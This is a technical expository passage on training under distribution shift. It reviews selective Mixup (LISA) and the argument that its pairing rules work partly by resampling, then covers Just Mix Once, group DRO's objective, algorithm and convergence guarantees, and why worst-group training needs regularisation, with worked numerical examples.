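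In Camelyon17, for example, the new domain is a hospital, and the network has to detect tumours in images of lymph-node tissue. Yao and colleagues trained on three hospitals, validated on a fourth and tested on a fifth. Average accuracy was 70.3% with ERM, 71.2% with plain Mixup and 77.1% with LISA. These are means over ten runs with standard deviations of five to seven points, so the size of the gain is quite uncertain. LISA also came first on the other four datasets, beating ERM by 0.9 to 3.2 points, whereas plain Mixup did worse than ERM on three of them.

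One of the four, MetaShift, had several versions with shifts of different sizes. At test time, the network had to tell cats from dogs in photographs with shelves. The training cats were on sofas and beds, and the settings of the training dogs became less like the test photographs from version to version. LISA's lead over ERM grew from 1.2 points at the smallest shift to 4.3 at the largest.

Yang and colleagues later ran LISA on 12 datasets with subpopulation shift. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 69.5%, against 69.6% for group DRO and 62.0% for both ERM and plain Mixup. It did worse than ERM on a few datasets, but the overall gain seems real, though its cause is more disputed.

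### Pairing also resamples the data

Yao and colleagues believe that LISA works because mixing the right pairs cancels spurious correlations. In *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2024) noticed that a pairing rule also changes how often each kind of example appears in training. This change alone could improve accuracy, even without mixing.

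Suppose 90% of the training examples belong to class A and 10% to class B. With random pairs, each member of a pair has a 90% chance of being an A, so the average label gives A a share of

$$0.9\,\mathbb E[\lambda]+0.9\,\mathbb E[1-\lambda]=0.9$$

Now require the two members to have different classes. The first is still an A 90% of the time, but the second is an A only when the first is a B, which happens 10% of the time. With a symmetric weight, $\mathbb E[\lambda]=0.5$, and A's share becomes

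$$0.9\,\mathbb E[\lambda]+0.1\,\mathbb E[1-\lambda]=0.5$$

Each pair contains one A and one B, so the classes are now balanced. They would be just as balanced if both members of each pair went into the batch unmixed.

With more than two classes the balancing is partial. Teney and colleagues prove that cross-class pairing makes the class distribution more even, or leaves it unchanged if it was already uniform. Their proof assumes that the partners come evenly from the other classes. If class $i$ has share $p_i$ and there are $C$ classes, its new distance from an equal share is

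$$\frac12\left(p_i+\frac{1-p_i}{C-1}\right)-\frac1C=\frac{C-2}{2(C-1)}\left(p_i-\frac1C\right)$$

This is zero for two classes, a quarter of the old distance for three, and about half for very many.

Pairing across backgrounds within a class works in a similar way. In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. If every bird is paired with one of the same class on the other background, each pair has one water background and one land background, so the average share of water is 0.5 for both classes. This removes the link between background and label, and again it doesn't depend on mixing.

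The next table shows how often each group would be drawn under the two rules, calculated from the group sizes. The shares Teney and colleagues measured are within about two percentage points of the calculated ones.

| Sampling | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 73% | 4% | 1% | 22% |
| Same label, different background | 38% | 38% | 12% | 12% |
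| Same background, different label | 37% | 13% | 37% | 13% |

Both rules remove the link between bird and background, but only the second also makes waterbirds and landbirds equally common. Its drawback is that the 56 waterbirds on land must supply 37% of the draws, so each appears about 32 times for every 4,795 images drawn.

In LISA's subpopulation experiments, the balancing went further, because each training step drew a batch from every group. Some of the evidence for the original explanation therefore fits resampling equally well. When Yao and colleagues made all the groups the same size, LISA scored 87.1% on Waterbirds and ERM scored 88.1%, and the two were also close on Colored MNIST and CelebA. They conclude that LISA's gains come from removing spurious correlations, but gains that came from balancing the groups would also vanish on balanced data.

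Their measurements of invariance have a similar problem. On Colored MNIST, a simple classifier could guess a digit's colour from LISA's logits 58% of the time, compared with 83% for ERM and 92% for plain Mixup. This is decent evidence that LISA makes a network rely less on colour, but the comparison did not include a network trained on balanced groups, which might also rely less on colour.

LISA's theory also leaves this question open, because neither of its two theorems compares LISA with balanced sampling. Yao and colleagues model each group as a Gaussian distribution and fit a linear classifier. They assume that the difference between the two class means is the same in every domain, and that the spurious correlation is strong. The first theorem shows that, under these assumptions and with enough data, LISA has a lower worst-group error than ERM or plain Mixup. The second extends this result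 to a new domain, with further conditions on where its data lie.

### Taking the mixing out

Teney and colleagues tested their explanation with an ablation. They selected pairs with each rule, put the paired examples into the batch without mixing them, and dropped half at random to keep the batch size the same. Any difference from ERM must then come from the sampling.

They ran this on Waterbirds, CivilComments and three datasets that change over time. Yearbook contains school portraits to classify as male or female. MIMIC-Readmission contains hospital records, from which the model predicts whether the patient will return within 15 days. The third contains research paper titles to sort into 172 subjects.

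| Dataset | Chosen pairs without mixing | Effect of mixing them |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Large gain from the best rule | No advantage over the best resampling |
| CivilComments | Large gain from the best rule | The best rule does worse |
| MIMIC-Readmission | Gain from cross-class pairs | Small further gain |
| Paper titles | Gain | Further gain |
| Yearbook | Gain only from cross-class pairs | Clear gain from same-class pairs |

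On Waterbirds, the best version of selective Mixup paired different birds on the same background, and it did no better than sampling equally from all four groups. The pairing rules also ranked similarly with and without mixing. Resampling therefore seems to explain all of LISA's advantage on this dataset.

Sampling more evenly doesn't always help. Drawing equally from all 172 subjects did much worse than ERM because the test set is far from uniform. Accuracy rose as the training proportions approached those of the test set. Sampling subjects in the test proportions followed the same trend, although this uses test-set information that should not be available in training.

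I find the ablation convincing on sampling, but it may understate the value of mixing. Teney and colleagues used hyperparameters first validated with ERM, which might not suit Mixup. In their main Waterbirds and CivilComments experiments, they trained only a linear classifier on fixed features, though they got similar results when they fine-tuned whole networks with fewer methods. They also reran every baseline in their own code, partly because they had found unexplained constants in LISA's implementation.

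### When the test proportions move the other way

Balancing helps only if the test data are more balanced than the training data, or if the metric weights them as if they were. Teney and colleagues call this "regression toward the mean" and found it in all five datasets. In the three that change over time, the classes became more balanced in later years. In Waterbirds and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy weights every group equally, however rare.

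Suppose cross-class pairing changes the training class split from 70/30 to 50/50. This narrows the gap to a 55/45 test split from 15 percentage points to 5, but widens the gap to a 90/10 test split from 20 points to 40.

Teney and colleagues checked this by reversing Yearbook. In the original task, models are trained on portraits from 1930 to 1970 and tested on later ones. They trained on the later portraits and tested on the earlier ones, so the classes were less balanced at test time than in training. As they predicted, methods that had helped on the original task now did harm.

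The five datasets don't show how often shifts go in the favourable direction, because Teney and colleagues chose datasets on which selective Mixup had already worked. LISA's objective doesn't model the shift, but using its pairing rules still means betting that the test data will be more balanced than the training data.

Balancing groups also does not protect against changes within a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species within a minority group of Waterbirds, and most of the methods it compared lost a lot of worst-group accuracy.

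### Just Mix Once: pairing without group labels

Giannone, Havrylov and colleagues (2022), in *Just Mix Once*, adapted selective mixing to training sets without group labels. Their method has two phases:

1. Train an ordinary network briefly and mark the examples that it still gets wrong. Networks tend to learn common patterns first, so many of the marked examples should come from minority groups.
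2. Train again, mixing each marked example with an unmarked one of the same class and keeping their shared label.

The first phase resembles that of Just Train Twice (JTT), an earlier method that then repeats the marked examples many times instead of mixing them. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. Only group DRO had group labels for the training data.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
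|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 82.8 | 72.6 |
| Just Mix Once | 88.5 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |

Just Mix Once slightly beat JTT on the two image datasets and tied with it on the text dataset. I think a gap of one or two points is weak evidence of a real difference, because ERM scores 63.7%, 69.1% and 72.6% on Waterbirds in the three papers cited here that report it.

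The method still needs a small validation set with group labels, to decide when to stop the first phase and which final model to keep. It is also sensitive to the mixing weights. Uniform weights beat ERM but not JTT, so on Waterbirds and CelebA Giannone and colleagues used a skewed distribution for half of the training, intended to favour the marked examples. The method cannot work if the spurious attribute matches the label perfectly, because there are then no exceptions to mark. LISA would have the same problem, since there would be no waterbirds on land to mix with the waterbirds on water.

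Giannone and colleagues explain the method by assuming that a network's representation separates the class from the spurious attribute and varies linearly with the attribute. Mixing two waterbirds then produces an example from an in-between group, with a background partway from water to land. But the pairing also resamples the data, since with symmetric mixing weights the marked examples get half of the total weight in their class, however few they are. Giannone and colleagues compare this to JTT's oversampling.

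The most informative experiment in Just Mix Once gave both its method and JTT the true minority examples instead of the guessed ones. Just Mix Once reached 86.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA, while JTT reached 75.9% and 57.2%. The paper suggests that JTT repeated the minority examples too often. Mixing may therefore be a gentler way to use a few rare examples, although a lower repetition rate might have helped JTT as well.

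### What is left for interpolation

The best evidence that mixing itself helps comes from mixing pairs of the same class, regardless of domain. This leaves the proportions of classes and domains unchanged, so resampling cannot explain a gain. On Yearbook, Teney and colleagues found that mixing such pairs clearly beat ERM, and that combining it with balanced classes gave the best result.

LISA used exactly this rule on three datasets, and beat ERM by 6.8 points on new hospitals in Camelyon17, 3.2 on later satellite images in FMoW and 2.0 on new laboratory batches in RxRx1. The resampling explanation therefore doesn't account for these gains. LISA mixed the images with CutMix, so the gains are evidence for combining images of the same class rather than for averaging pixels. Mixing within a class made no difference in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, but their test images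 resembled the training images. Perhaps within-class mixing is mainly useful under a shift, when it exposes the network to more varied versions of each class.

Recent work has done little to test this. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) both give the original explanation of why LISA works. *Selective Mixup for Debiasing Question Selection in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2025) applies selective mixing to software that chooses exam questions for each student. Pairs that conflicted with the existing bias gave the most stable improvements on two datasets. The experiment compared pairing rules, so it supports careful pairing but cannot separate the effect of mixing from that of resampling.

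When group labels are available, it makes sense to try balanced sampling first and then check whether mixing improves on it. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for handling shifts in where data come from, recommends resampling and reweighting as fast methods without hyperparameters. LISA requires tuning at least the mixing distribution and $p_{\text{sel}}$, and this extra tuning does not appear to improve results on Waterbirds.

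## Minimising the loss of the worst group

Balanced sampling sets each group's weight before training starts. Group DRO adjusts the weights during training, giving more weight to the groups with the highest current loss. Sagawa and colleagues derive it by minimising the worst-case loss over possible test distributions.

### The objective

Let $R_g(\theta)$ be the model's expected loss on group $g$, for groups $1,\dots,m$. If a test distribution mixes the groups in proportions $q_1,\dots,q_m$, the expected loss on it is $\sum_g q_gR_g(\theta)$. Group DRO looks for the model that does best under the worst proportions:

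$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q\in\Delta_m}\ \sum_{g=1}^{m}q_g\,R_g(\theta)$$

Here $\Delta_m$ is the set of all lists of $m$ non-negative numbers that sum to 1.

The maximum runs over infinitely many mixtures but is easy to find. A weighted average can't exceed the largest of the numbers it averages, and putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss reaches that number. The worst mixture is therefore always a single group (mixing two groups that tie for worst is no worse), and the objective becomes

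$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ R_g(\theta)$$

In training, the average loss over a group's examples stands in for $R_g$, hence the need for group labels.

Suppose 95% of the training data belong to a common group and 5% to a rare one, and there are two models to choose from.

| Model | Loss on common group | Loss on rare group | Average training loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
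| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.305 | 0.4 |

ERM picks A and group DRO picks B. If the rare group's share of the test data is $s$, then A's loss is $0.1+1.4s$ and B's is $0.3+0.1s$, so B has the lower loss when $s$ is above about 15%. B's loss is at most 0.4 on any mixture of the two groups, while A's can reach 1.5. But if the test proportions match the training proportions, B's loss is almost twice A's.

The general bound is that, for every $q$ in $\Delta_m$,

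$$\sum_g q_g\,R_g(\theta)\ \le\ \max_g R_g(\theta)$$

This bound holds for any model, and group DRO tries to make its right-hand side small. The test proportions can be unknown, but the test data must be a mixture of the same groups. The bound applies to expected loss, which can be far above training loss in a large network, so Sagawa and colleagues had to combine group DRO with strong regularisation.

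A bound on the loss can give only a weak guarantee about accuracy. With two classes and cross-entropy, every misclassified example has a loss of at least $\log 2\approx0.69$, so an average loss of 0.4 only rules out error rates above 58%.

### Why groups and not a ball around the training data

Many other forms of distributionally robust optimisation need no group labels. They take the worst case over a ball of all distributions $Q$ whose divergence from the training distribution $P$ is at most some $\delta$. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, study $f$-divergences, $\mathbb E_P[f(Q/P)]$, where $f$ is convex and $f(1)=0$. Choosing $f(t)=t\log t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Finding the worst distribution in such a ball amounts to giving each example its own weight.

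A ball large enough to include the shift we care about also includes unrealistic shifts. In Waterbirds, a distribution made up only of the 56 waterbirds on land has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\log(4795/56)\approx4.45$ from the training data. Any other 56 training images give the same divergence, so a ball that includes this distribution also includes one made up of the 56 blurriest or most badly labelled images. Sagawa and colleagues call models trained against such implausible distributions "overly pessimistic". The group set allows an equally large shift, but with four groups only three proportions can vary freely.

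Hu and colleagues found a less obvious problem with balls in classification. When the loss counts mistakes, the worst-case error over the ball ranks models in the same order as ordinary training error, as long as the worst case stays below 100%. The worst reweighting moves weight from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones, and the resulting error depends only on how many examples the model misclassifies, not on which ones.

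For example, suppose the ball allows each example's weight to at most double. One model misclassifies 4% of all examples, all of them in a group that makes up 5% of the data. A second model misclassifies 6% of every group. The first model has the lower worst-case error over the ball, at 8% compared with 12%, and is also better under ERM. The second is better under group DRO because its worst-group error is 6%, compared with 80% for the first.

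The problem remains with a smooth training loss such as cross-entropy. Hu and colleagues prove that, when the training distribution is known exactly and the model's flexibility is unlimited, the ball objective has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. With finite data and a single-output model, each stationary point of the ball objective (a point where the gradient is zero) is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to outliers. In regression, the steeper loss may bring real robustness, because the test metric is usually the same as the training loss.

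They remedy this by assuming some structure in the shift. Sagawa and colleagues credit them with an early use of group DRO to handle label shift.

### The algorithm

The direct way to minimise the worst group's loss is to compute every group's average loss at each step and take a gradient step on the highest. This requires a pass through all the data for every step, and the target can jump from one group to another. Sagawa and colleagues tried an earlier algorithm that picks the worst group at each iteration and found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and repeats four operations:

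1. Pick a group $g$ uniformly at random and draw an example $(x,y)$ from it.
2. Compute the loss $\ell$ on that example and multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q\ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is the step size for the weights.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the network with a weighted gradient step, $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla\ell$.

Because the groups are sampled equally often, a group's size has no direct effect on its weight. In practice, Sagawa and colleagues use small batches instead of single examples and add momentum to the network's updates. A pass through the data takes less than 5% longer than in ordinary training.

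It is easier to follow the weights when all of them change at once:

$$q_g\ \leftarrow\ \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta_q\ell_g}}{\sum_{j}q_j\,e^{\eta_q\ell_j}}$$

Take two groups with equal weights, average losses of 0.2 and 1.2, and a step size of 1. The first group's new weight is

$$\frac{0.5\,e^{0.2}}{0.5\,e^{0.2}+0.5\,e^{1.2}}=\frac{0.61}{0.61+1.66}\approx0.27$$

and the second group's is about 0.73. If the losses stayed the same, another update would give 0.12 and 0.88, and a third 0.05 and 0.95, so the weights would approach the single worst group. But the gradient steps now favour the second group, so its loss should fall, perhaps at the first group's expense. Once the two losses are equal, the weights stop changing. With a step size of 0.01, the first update would only have moved the weights to 0.4975 and 0.5025, which is closer to the gradual change the algorithm relies on.

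### How fast it converges

Sagawa and colleagues prove a convergence rate for the average $\bar\theta$ of the parameters over all $T$ steps. The error $\varepsilon_T$ is the worst-group loss of $\bar\theta$ minus the lowest worst-group loss that any allowed model can reach. In expectation,

$$\mathbb E[\varepsilon_T]\ \le\ 2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,\big(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\log m\big)}{T}}$$

where $B_\Theta$ limits the norm of the parameters, $B_\nabla$ the size of the gradient and $B_\ell$ the loss. The bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, so halving it takes four times as many steps. With all three limits equal to 1 and four groups, it takes about 153,000 steps to guarantee an error below 0.1.

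The theorem requires both the loss and the set of allowed parameters to be convex. For the loss, this means that averaging the parameters of two models never gives a loss above the average of their losses. Linear and logistic regression have this property, but neural networks don't. The guarantee also applies to parameters averaged over training, whereas people usually keep one checkpoint. If the algorithm keeps drawing from a fixed training set, the guarantee covers only the worst-group training loss.

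Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, trace the factor $m$ to how the algorithm samples. Each step draws from a single group, so the algorithm has to multiply that group's loss by $m$ to get an estimate that is correct on average, and this makes the estimate noisy. Reaching an error of $\epsilon$ then takes on the order of $m^2\log m/\epsilon^2$ examples. Drawing one example from every group at each step reduces this to $m\log m/\epsilon^2$, which is close to the proven minimum of $m/\epsilon^2$. In the four-group illustration, the number of examples falls from 153,000 to about 38,000.

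They match this order with one example per step by sampling groups in proportion to their weights. They then update the weights with a multi-armed bandit method, which is designed for settings where only the chosen option's payoff is observed.

The newest result of this kind concerns workers that each keep their own data and exchange information over a network. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization over Decentralized Networks*, prove a rate of order $\sqrt{\log m/T}$ for the model each worker holds, whereas earlier guarantees applied to an average across the workers, which no worker has. The new proof builds on online convex optimisation, so it does not cover neural networks.

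### Would fixed weights do as well?

Importance weighting minimises $\sum_g w_gR_g(\theta)$ with weights chosen in advance, and balanced sampling is the case where all the weights are equal. If some set of fixed weights always gave the same model as group DRO, then changing the weights during training, as group DRO does, would only be a way to find that set.

For convex losses this is essentially true. Suppose a model predicts the same number $\theta$ for everyone and pays the squared error. Labels in group 1 average 0 with a variance of 0.3, and labels in group 2 are always 1, so

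$$R_1=\theta^2+0.3,\qquad R_2=(1-\theta)^2$$

With fixed weights that sum to 1, the best prediction is $\theta=w_2$.

| Training | Weight on group 2 | Prediction | $R_1$ | $R_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, with 5% of the data in group 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Group DRO | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Weights of 0.65 and 0.35 reproduce the group DRO solution exactly. Equal weights overcorrect because group 1 is noisier.

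Sagawa and colleagues prove in general that if the loss is continuous and convex, and the parameter set and uncertainty set are convex, closed and bounded, then the group DRO solution also minimises the average loss under some fixed distribution in the uncertainty set. The expected loss is convex in the parameters and linear in the mixture, so choosing the model first or the mixture first gives the same value. In the example, if we fix group 2's weight $w$ and then fit the model, the weighted loss is $0.3+0.7w-w^2$. Its maximum, 0.4225 at $w=0.35$, equals the worst-group loss of the group DRO model.

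The equivalence is hard to use in practice because finding the right weights means solving the robust problem. In the example, the weights depend on the noise in group 1, which can't be determined from the group sizes. Fixed weights may also fail to identify the robust model. If the two losses are $\theta$ and $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1, group DRO gives $\theta = 0.5$. Equal weights make every $\theta$ equally good, and any other weights give $\theta = 0$ or $\theta = 1$, where the worst-group loss is 1.

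With non-convex losses, there may be no weights for which minimising the weighted loss gives the robust model. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points and one parameter. The robust model has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but every choice of weights gives a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0. This can happen if one model has losses of 0 and 1 on the two points, another has 1 and 0, and the robust model has 0.6 on both. The robust model's weighted loss is then always 0.6, while the better of the other two has a weighted loss of at most 0.5. Convexity would rule this out, because a model halfway between the first two would have a loss of at most 0.5 on each point.

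Whether this gap matters in practice is less clear. Arjovsky and colleagues showed that a worst-group solution is a stationary point of some weighted average loss, and *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (Słowik and Bottou, 2021) shows that this result needs only differentiable group losses. The result holds because, if no weighted average of the group gradients is zero, some direction lowers every group's loss at once, so the point can't minimise the worst group's loss.

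But a stationary point can be a maximum. In one of their examples, the two group losses are $\tanh(1+w)$ and $\tanh(1-w)$, plus a tiny quadratic term. At $w=0$ both losses are 0.76, and a small move in either direction raises one of them, so this is the robust solution. The equally weighted average is also 0.76 there but drops to 0.48 at $w=1$ or $w=-1$. Gradient descent on the average therefore moves away from the robust solution.

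Słowik and Bottou conclude that algorithms which alternate between reweighting groups and descending the weighted loss will miss such solutions. They see no substantial practical difference between these algorithms and training on a well-chosen mixture. They also expect such peaks to be rare in overparameterised networks, whose loss surfaces tend to be nearly flat except in a few directions that curve upward, but they call this a "safe bet" and do not prove it.

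If they are right, group DRO's practical advantage over fixed weights is mostly that it finds the weights automatically. This can still matter, because weighting by inverse group size did worse than ERM on MultiNLI in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments.

### When one group is simply harder

Group DRO compares raw losses, so a group with noisy labels can dominate the objective. If the noise variance in group 1 of the example rises from 0.3 to 1 or more, the solution is $\theta=0$, which minimises the loss of group 1 alone and leaves group 2 with a loss of 1. No choice of $\theta$ can bring group 1's loss below its noise level.

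Słowik and Bottou describe the same problem with data from bad cameras, where small gains on the deficient group cost every other group a lot. They suggest subtracting a constant from each group's loss before taking the maximum:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \big(R_g(\theta)-r_g\big)$$

A natural choice for $r_g$ is the lowest loss that a model trained only for group $g$ can reach. In the example, this removes the noise from the comparison and gives $\theta=0.5$ at any variance. But $r_g$ is hard to estimate well for a group with 56 images, and choosing other constants means deciding which gaps between groups are acceptable. No shared model can do better than $r_g$ on group $g$, so if the model trained only for that group performs too poorly, Słowik and Bottou recommend investigating the cause, such as bad data, instead of using group DRO.

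Zhang, Bai and colleagues propose minimising the average of the $k$ highest group losses, which reduces the influence of a single outlier group. Setting $k=1$ gives ordinary group DRO, and setting $k$ to the number of groups, $m$, weights all groups equally. A larger $k$ therefore gives the other groups more weight but protects the worst group less.

### Theory for non-convex models

Most of the guarantees so far assume convexity, but most models trained with group DRO are neural networks. Two papers from 2026 show the current state of the theory.

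Khan and Xu (2026), in *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems*, study general minimax problems, where one set of variables minimises an objective and another maximises it. For smooth problems, they assume that adding a large enough quadratic term makes the objective convex in the minimising variables. They also assume that the objective's gradient in the maximising variables can't be tiny while the objective is far below its maximum. Group DRO meets the second condition because its objective is linear in the group weights. For group DRO, their result bounds the number of single-example gradient evaluations by order $\sqrt N/\epsilon^4$, where $N$ is the number of training examples.

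The algorithm finds an approximately stationary point, where small changes to the parameters can't lower the weighted loss much and small changes to the group weights can't raise it much. The model at that point may still have a high worst-group loss.

Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, prove something stronger about a much smaller model. Their model is a single neuron, $\sigma(w\cdot x)$, where $w$ is a vector of parameters and $\sigma$ is a known function such as ReLU. The squared loss of such a neuron is non-convex, and some labels may be arbitrarily wrong. Let $w_*$ be the neuron that is best under group DRO, and let $\mathrm{OPT}$ be its loss on its worst group. With high probability, their algorithm returns a $\hat w$ such that

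$$\lVert\hat w-w_*\rVert^2\ \le\ C\cdot\mathrm{OPT}+\epsilon$$

where $C$ is a constant greater than 1 that doesn't depend on the number of groups or inputs. This also bounds the loss of $\hat w$, up to another constant factor, under the group weights that are worst for $w_*$. Up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs $Kd/\epsilon^2$ examples for $K$ groups and $d$ inputs, which matches the best possible rate for convex group DRO.

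The proof requires that extreme inputs are rare in every group. It also requires that, for every possible $w$, the inputs well inside the region where the neuron is active vary in all directions. Some assumptions of this kind are unavoidable because fitting a single neuron is computationally intractable in general, even without groups. Computational limits also explain the constant $C$, since no polynomial-time algorithm can reach $C=1$ in this setting with arbitrary label noise, even with one group.

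If some neuron fits every group perfectly, $\mathrm{OPT}$ is zero and the algorithm recovers that neuron to any desired accuracy. If the best neuron has a worst-group loss of 0.4, the guaranteed bound is a multiple of 0.4 and may be too loose to be useful. Cao and colleagues also tried their method for updating group weights in language-model pre-training and report that it shows promise, but their theorem covers only a single neuron.

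## Why worst-group training needs regularisation

ERM and group DRO have different optima only when no single model does well on every group. In the earlier example with a common and a rare group, a third model with zero loss on both groups would be optimal for both methods. An overparameterised network can get very close to zero loss on both groups' training data.

The two training objectives then vanish together. Let $\hat R_g$ be the average training loss on group $g$ and $\alpha_g$ that group's share of the training data. The overall average is $\hat R=\sum_g\alpha_g\hat R_g$, and no term in the sum is negative, so

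$$\max_g \hat R_g\ \le\ \frac{\hat R}{\min_g\alpha_g}$$

In Waterbirds, the smallest group makes up about 1.2% of the training examples, so the worst group's training loss is at most 86 times the average over all examples. If that average is below one millionth, every group's training loss is below 0.0001.

At that point the group weights barely change. If two groups have losses of 0.001 and 0.0001 and the step size for the weights is 0.01, one update changes the ratio between their weights by 0.0009%. The gradients that the weights multiply are also tiny, so the weights have little effect on training.

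A group's test loss is its training loss plus its generalization gap. With training losses near zero, the gap makes up almost all of the test loss, and neither objective contains a term that limits the gap.

### Three datasets, with and without regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues showed this failure in practice and found a remedy. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on Waterbirds and CelebA, and a BERT language model on MultiNLI. Under standard settings, they made 300 training passes through Waterbirds, 50 through CelebA and 20 through MultiNLI.

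They then tried two kinds of regularisation. The first was stronger weight decay, an $\ell_2$ penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ added to the loss. They raised $\lambda$ from 0.0001, the usual value for a ResNet-50, to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The second was early stopping, which for the image networks meant a single pass through the data.

The table gives accuracy on the worst group in per cent.

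| Setting | Dataset | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
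| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

On CelebA, the clearest case, ERM and group DRO both fit almost every training example under standard settings, but their worst-group test accuracy is only 41.1%. With a strong penalty, group DRO reaches 86.7%, while ERM falls to 37.8%.

Regularisation made ERM worse on both image datasets. A penalised network can't fit all the training data, and because ERM minimises average loss, it sacrifices accuracy on a group that hardly affects the average. On Waterbirds, its training accuracy on the worst group fell from 100% to 35.7% with the penalty and to 7.1% with early stopping. Group DRO can't fit everything either, but it gives up accuracy elsewhere. Regularisation keeps test performance close to training performance, while the objective determines which groups do well in training.

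Waterbirds is a partial exception, because group DRO beat ERM there by 16.9 points under standard settings. Sagawa and colleagues report no improvement in this regime, which fits their results on the other two datasets but not on Waterbirds. The zero-loss argument doesn't rule out such a gain, because the two methods may arrive at different networks even if both networks fit the data and the training loss can't distinguish between them.

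The form of regularisation matters too. A stronger $\ell_2$ penalty did not help BERT on MultiNLI, where only early stopping worked. With early stopping, group DRO's average test accuracy was slightly lower than ERM's, by 0.6 points on Waterbirds, 2.8 on CelebA and 1.4 on MultiNLI.

### Allowing for the size of a group

Even a strongly regularised network overfits small groups more than large ones. In the penalised group DRO model for Waterbirds, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points on the smallest group and 1.0 on the largest. If all groups had the same training loss, the small groups would therefore have higher test losses.

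Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding an estimate of each group's gap before taking the maximum:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \left(\hat R_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$, and the experimenter chooses $C$. The square root comes from standard generalization bounds, which shrink at a rate of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of examples $n$ grows. The term is only a rule of thumb, though, and doesn't depend on the network.

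On Waterbirds, $C=2$ gave the best worst-group validation accuracy. The adjustment is then 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so the two groups have equal adjusted losses only when the training loss on the smaller group is 0.23 lower. Because the adjustment is a constant, it has no gradient and works only by changing the group weights. It would have no effect in ERM because it would add the same constant to every model's loss.

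This adjustment has the same form as the correction that Słowik and Bottou propose for groups with noisy labels. Their correction subtracts the loss that no model could avoid, whereas this one adds the loss that the model will probably incur on new examples.

The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points. On CelebA it raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.1 points, since the penalty had already made the gaps similar across groups. Too large a $C$ does harm. At $C=4$ on Waterbirds, the small groups did better but the large ones did worse.

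### Why reweighting alone changes little

The zero-loss problem also arises outside group DRO. According to Sagawa and colleagues, a 2019 study by Byrd and Lipton found that importance weighting has little effect on neural networks without regularisation.

A linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose it has more parameters than training examples, starts with all parameters at zero and learns by gradient descent on the weighted squared loss. Each step is

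$$w\ \leftarrow\ w+2\eta\sum_i q_i\,(y_i-w\cdot x_i)\,x_i$$

where $w$ is the vector of parameters, $q_i$ the weight on example $i$ and $\eta$ the step size. Every step adds some multiple of each training input, so $w$ is always a weighted sum of those inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such sum fits all the labels. Training must end there if the loss reaches zero, whatever the weights were and however they changed on the way.

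For example, suppose the common group consists of the input $(1,1,0)$ and the rare group of $(1,0,1)$, both with label 1. Training ends at $w=(2/3,1/3,1/3)$ whether the group weights are 0.95 and 0.05 or equal. The rule $w=(1,0,0)$ fits both examples just as well and uses only the feature they share, but training doesn't reach it with any positive group weights.

Once we add a penalty of $0.1\lVert w\rVert^2$, the best model depends on how the two examples are weighted. With a weight of 0.95 on the common example and 0.05 on the rare one, the best penalised model has an error of 0.04 on the common example and 0.30 on the rare one. With equal weights, both errors are 0.06.

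Deep networks are not linear, and group DRO's gain on Waterbirds under standard settings suggests that the group weights can still matter after every training prediction is correct. But the linear case shows why relying on this is unsafe.

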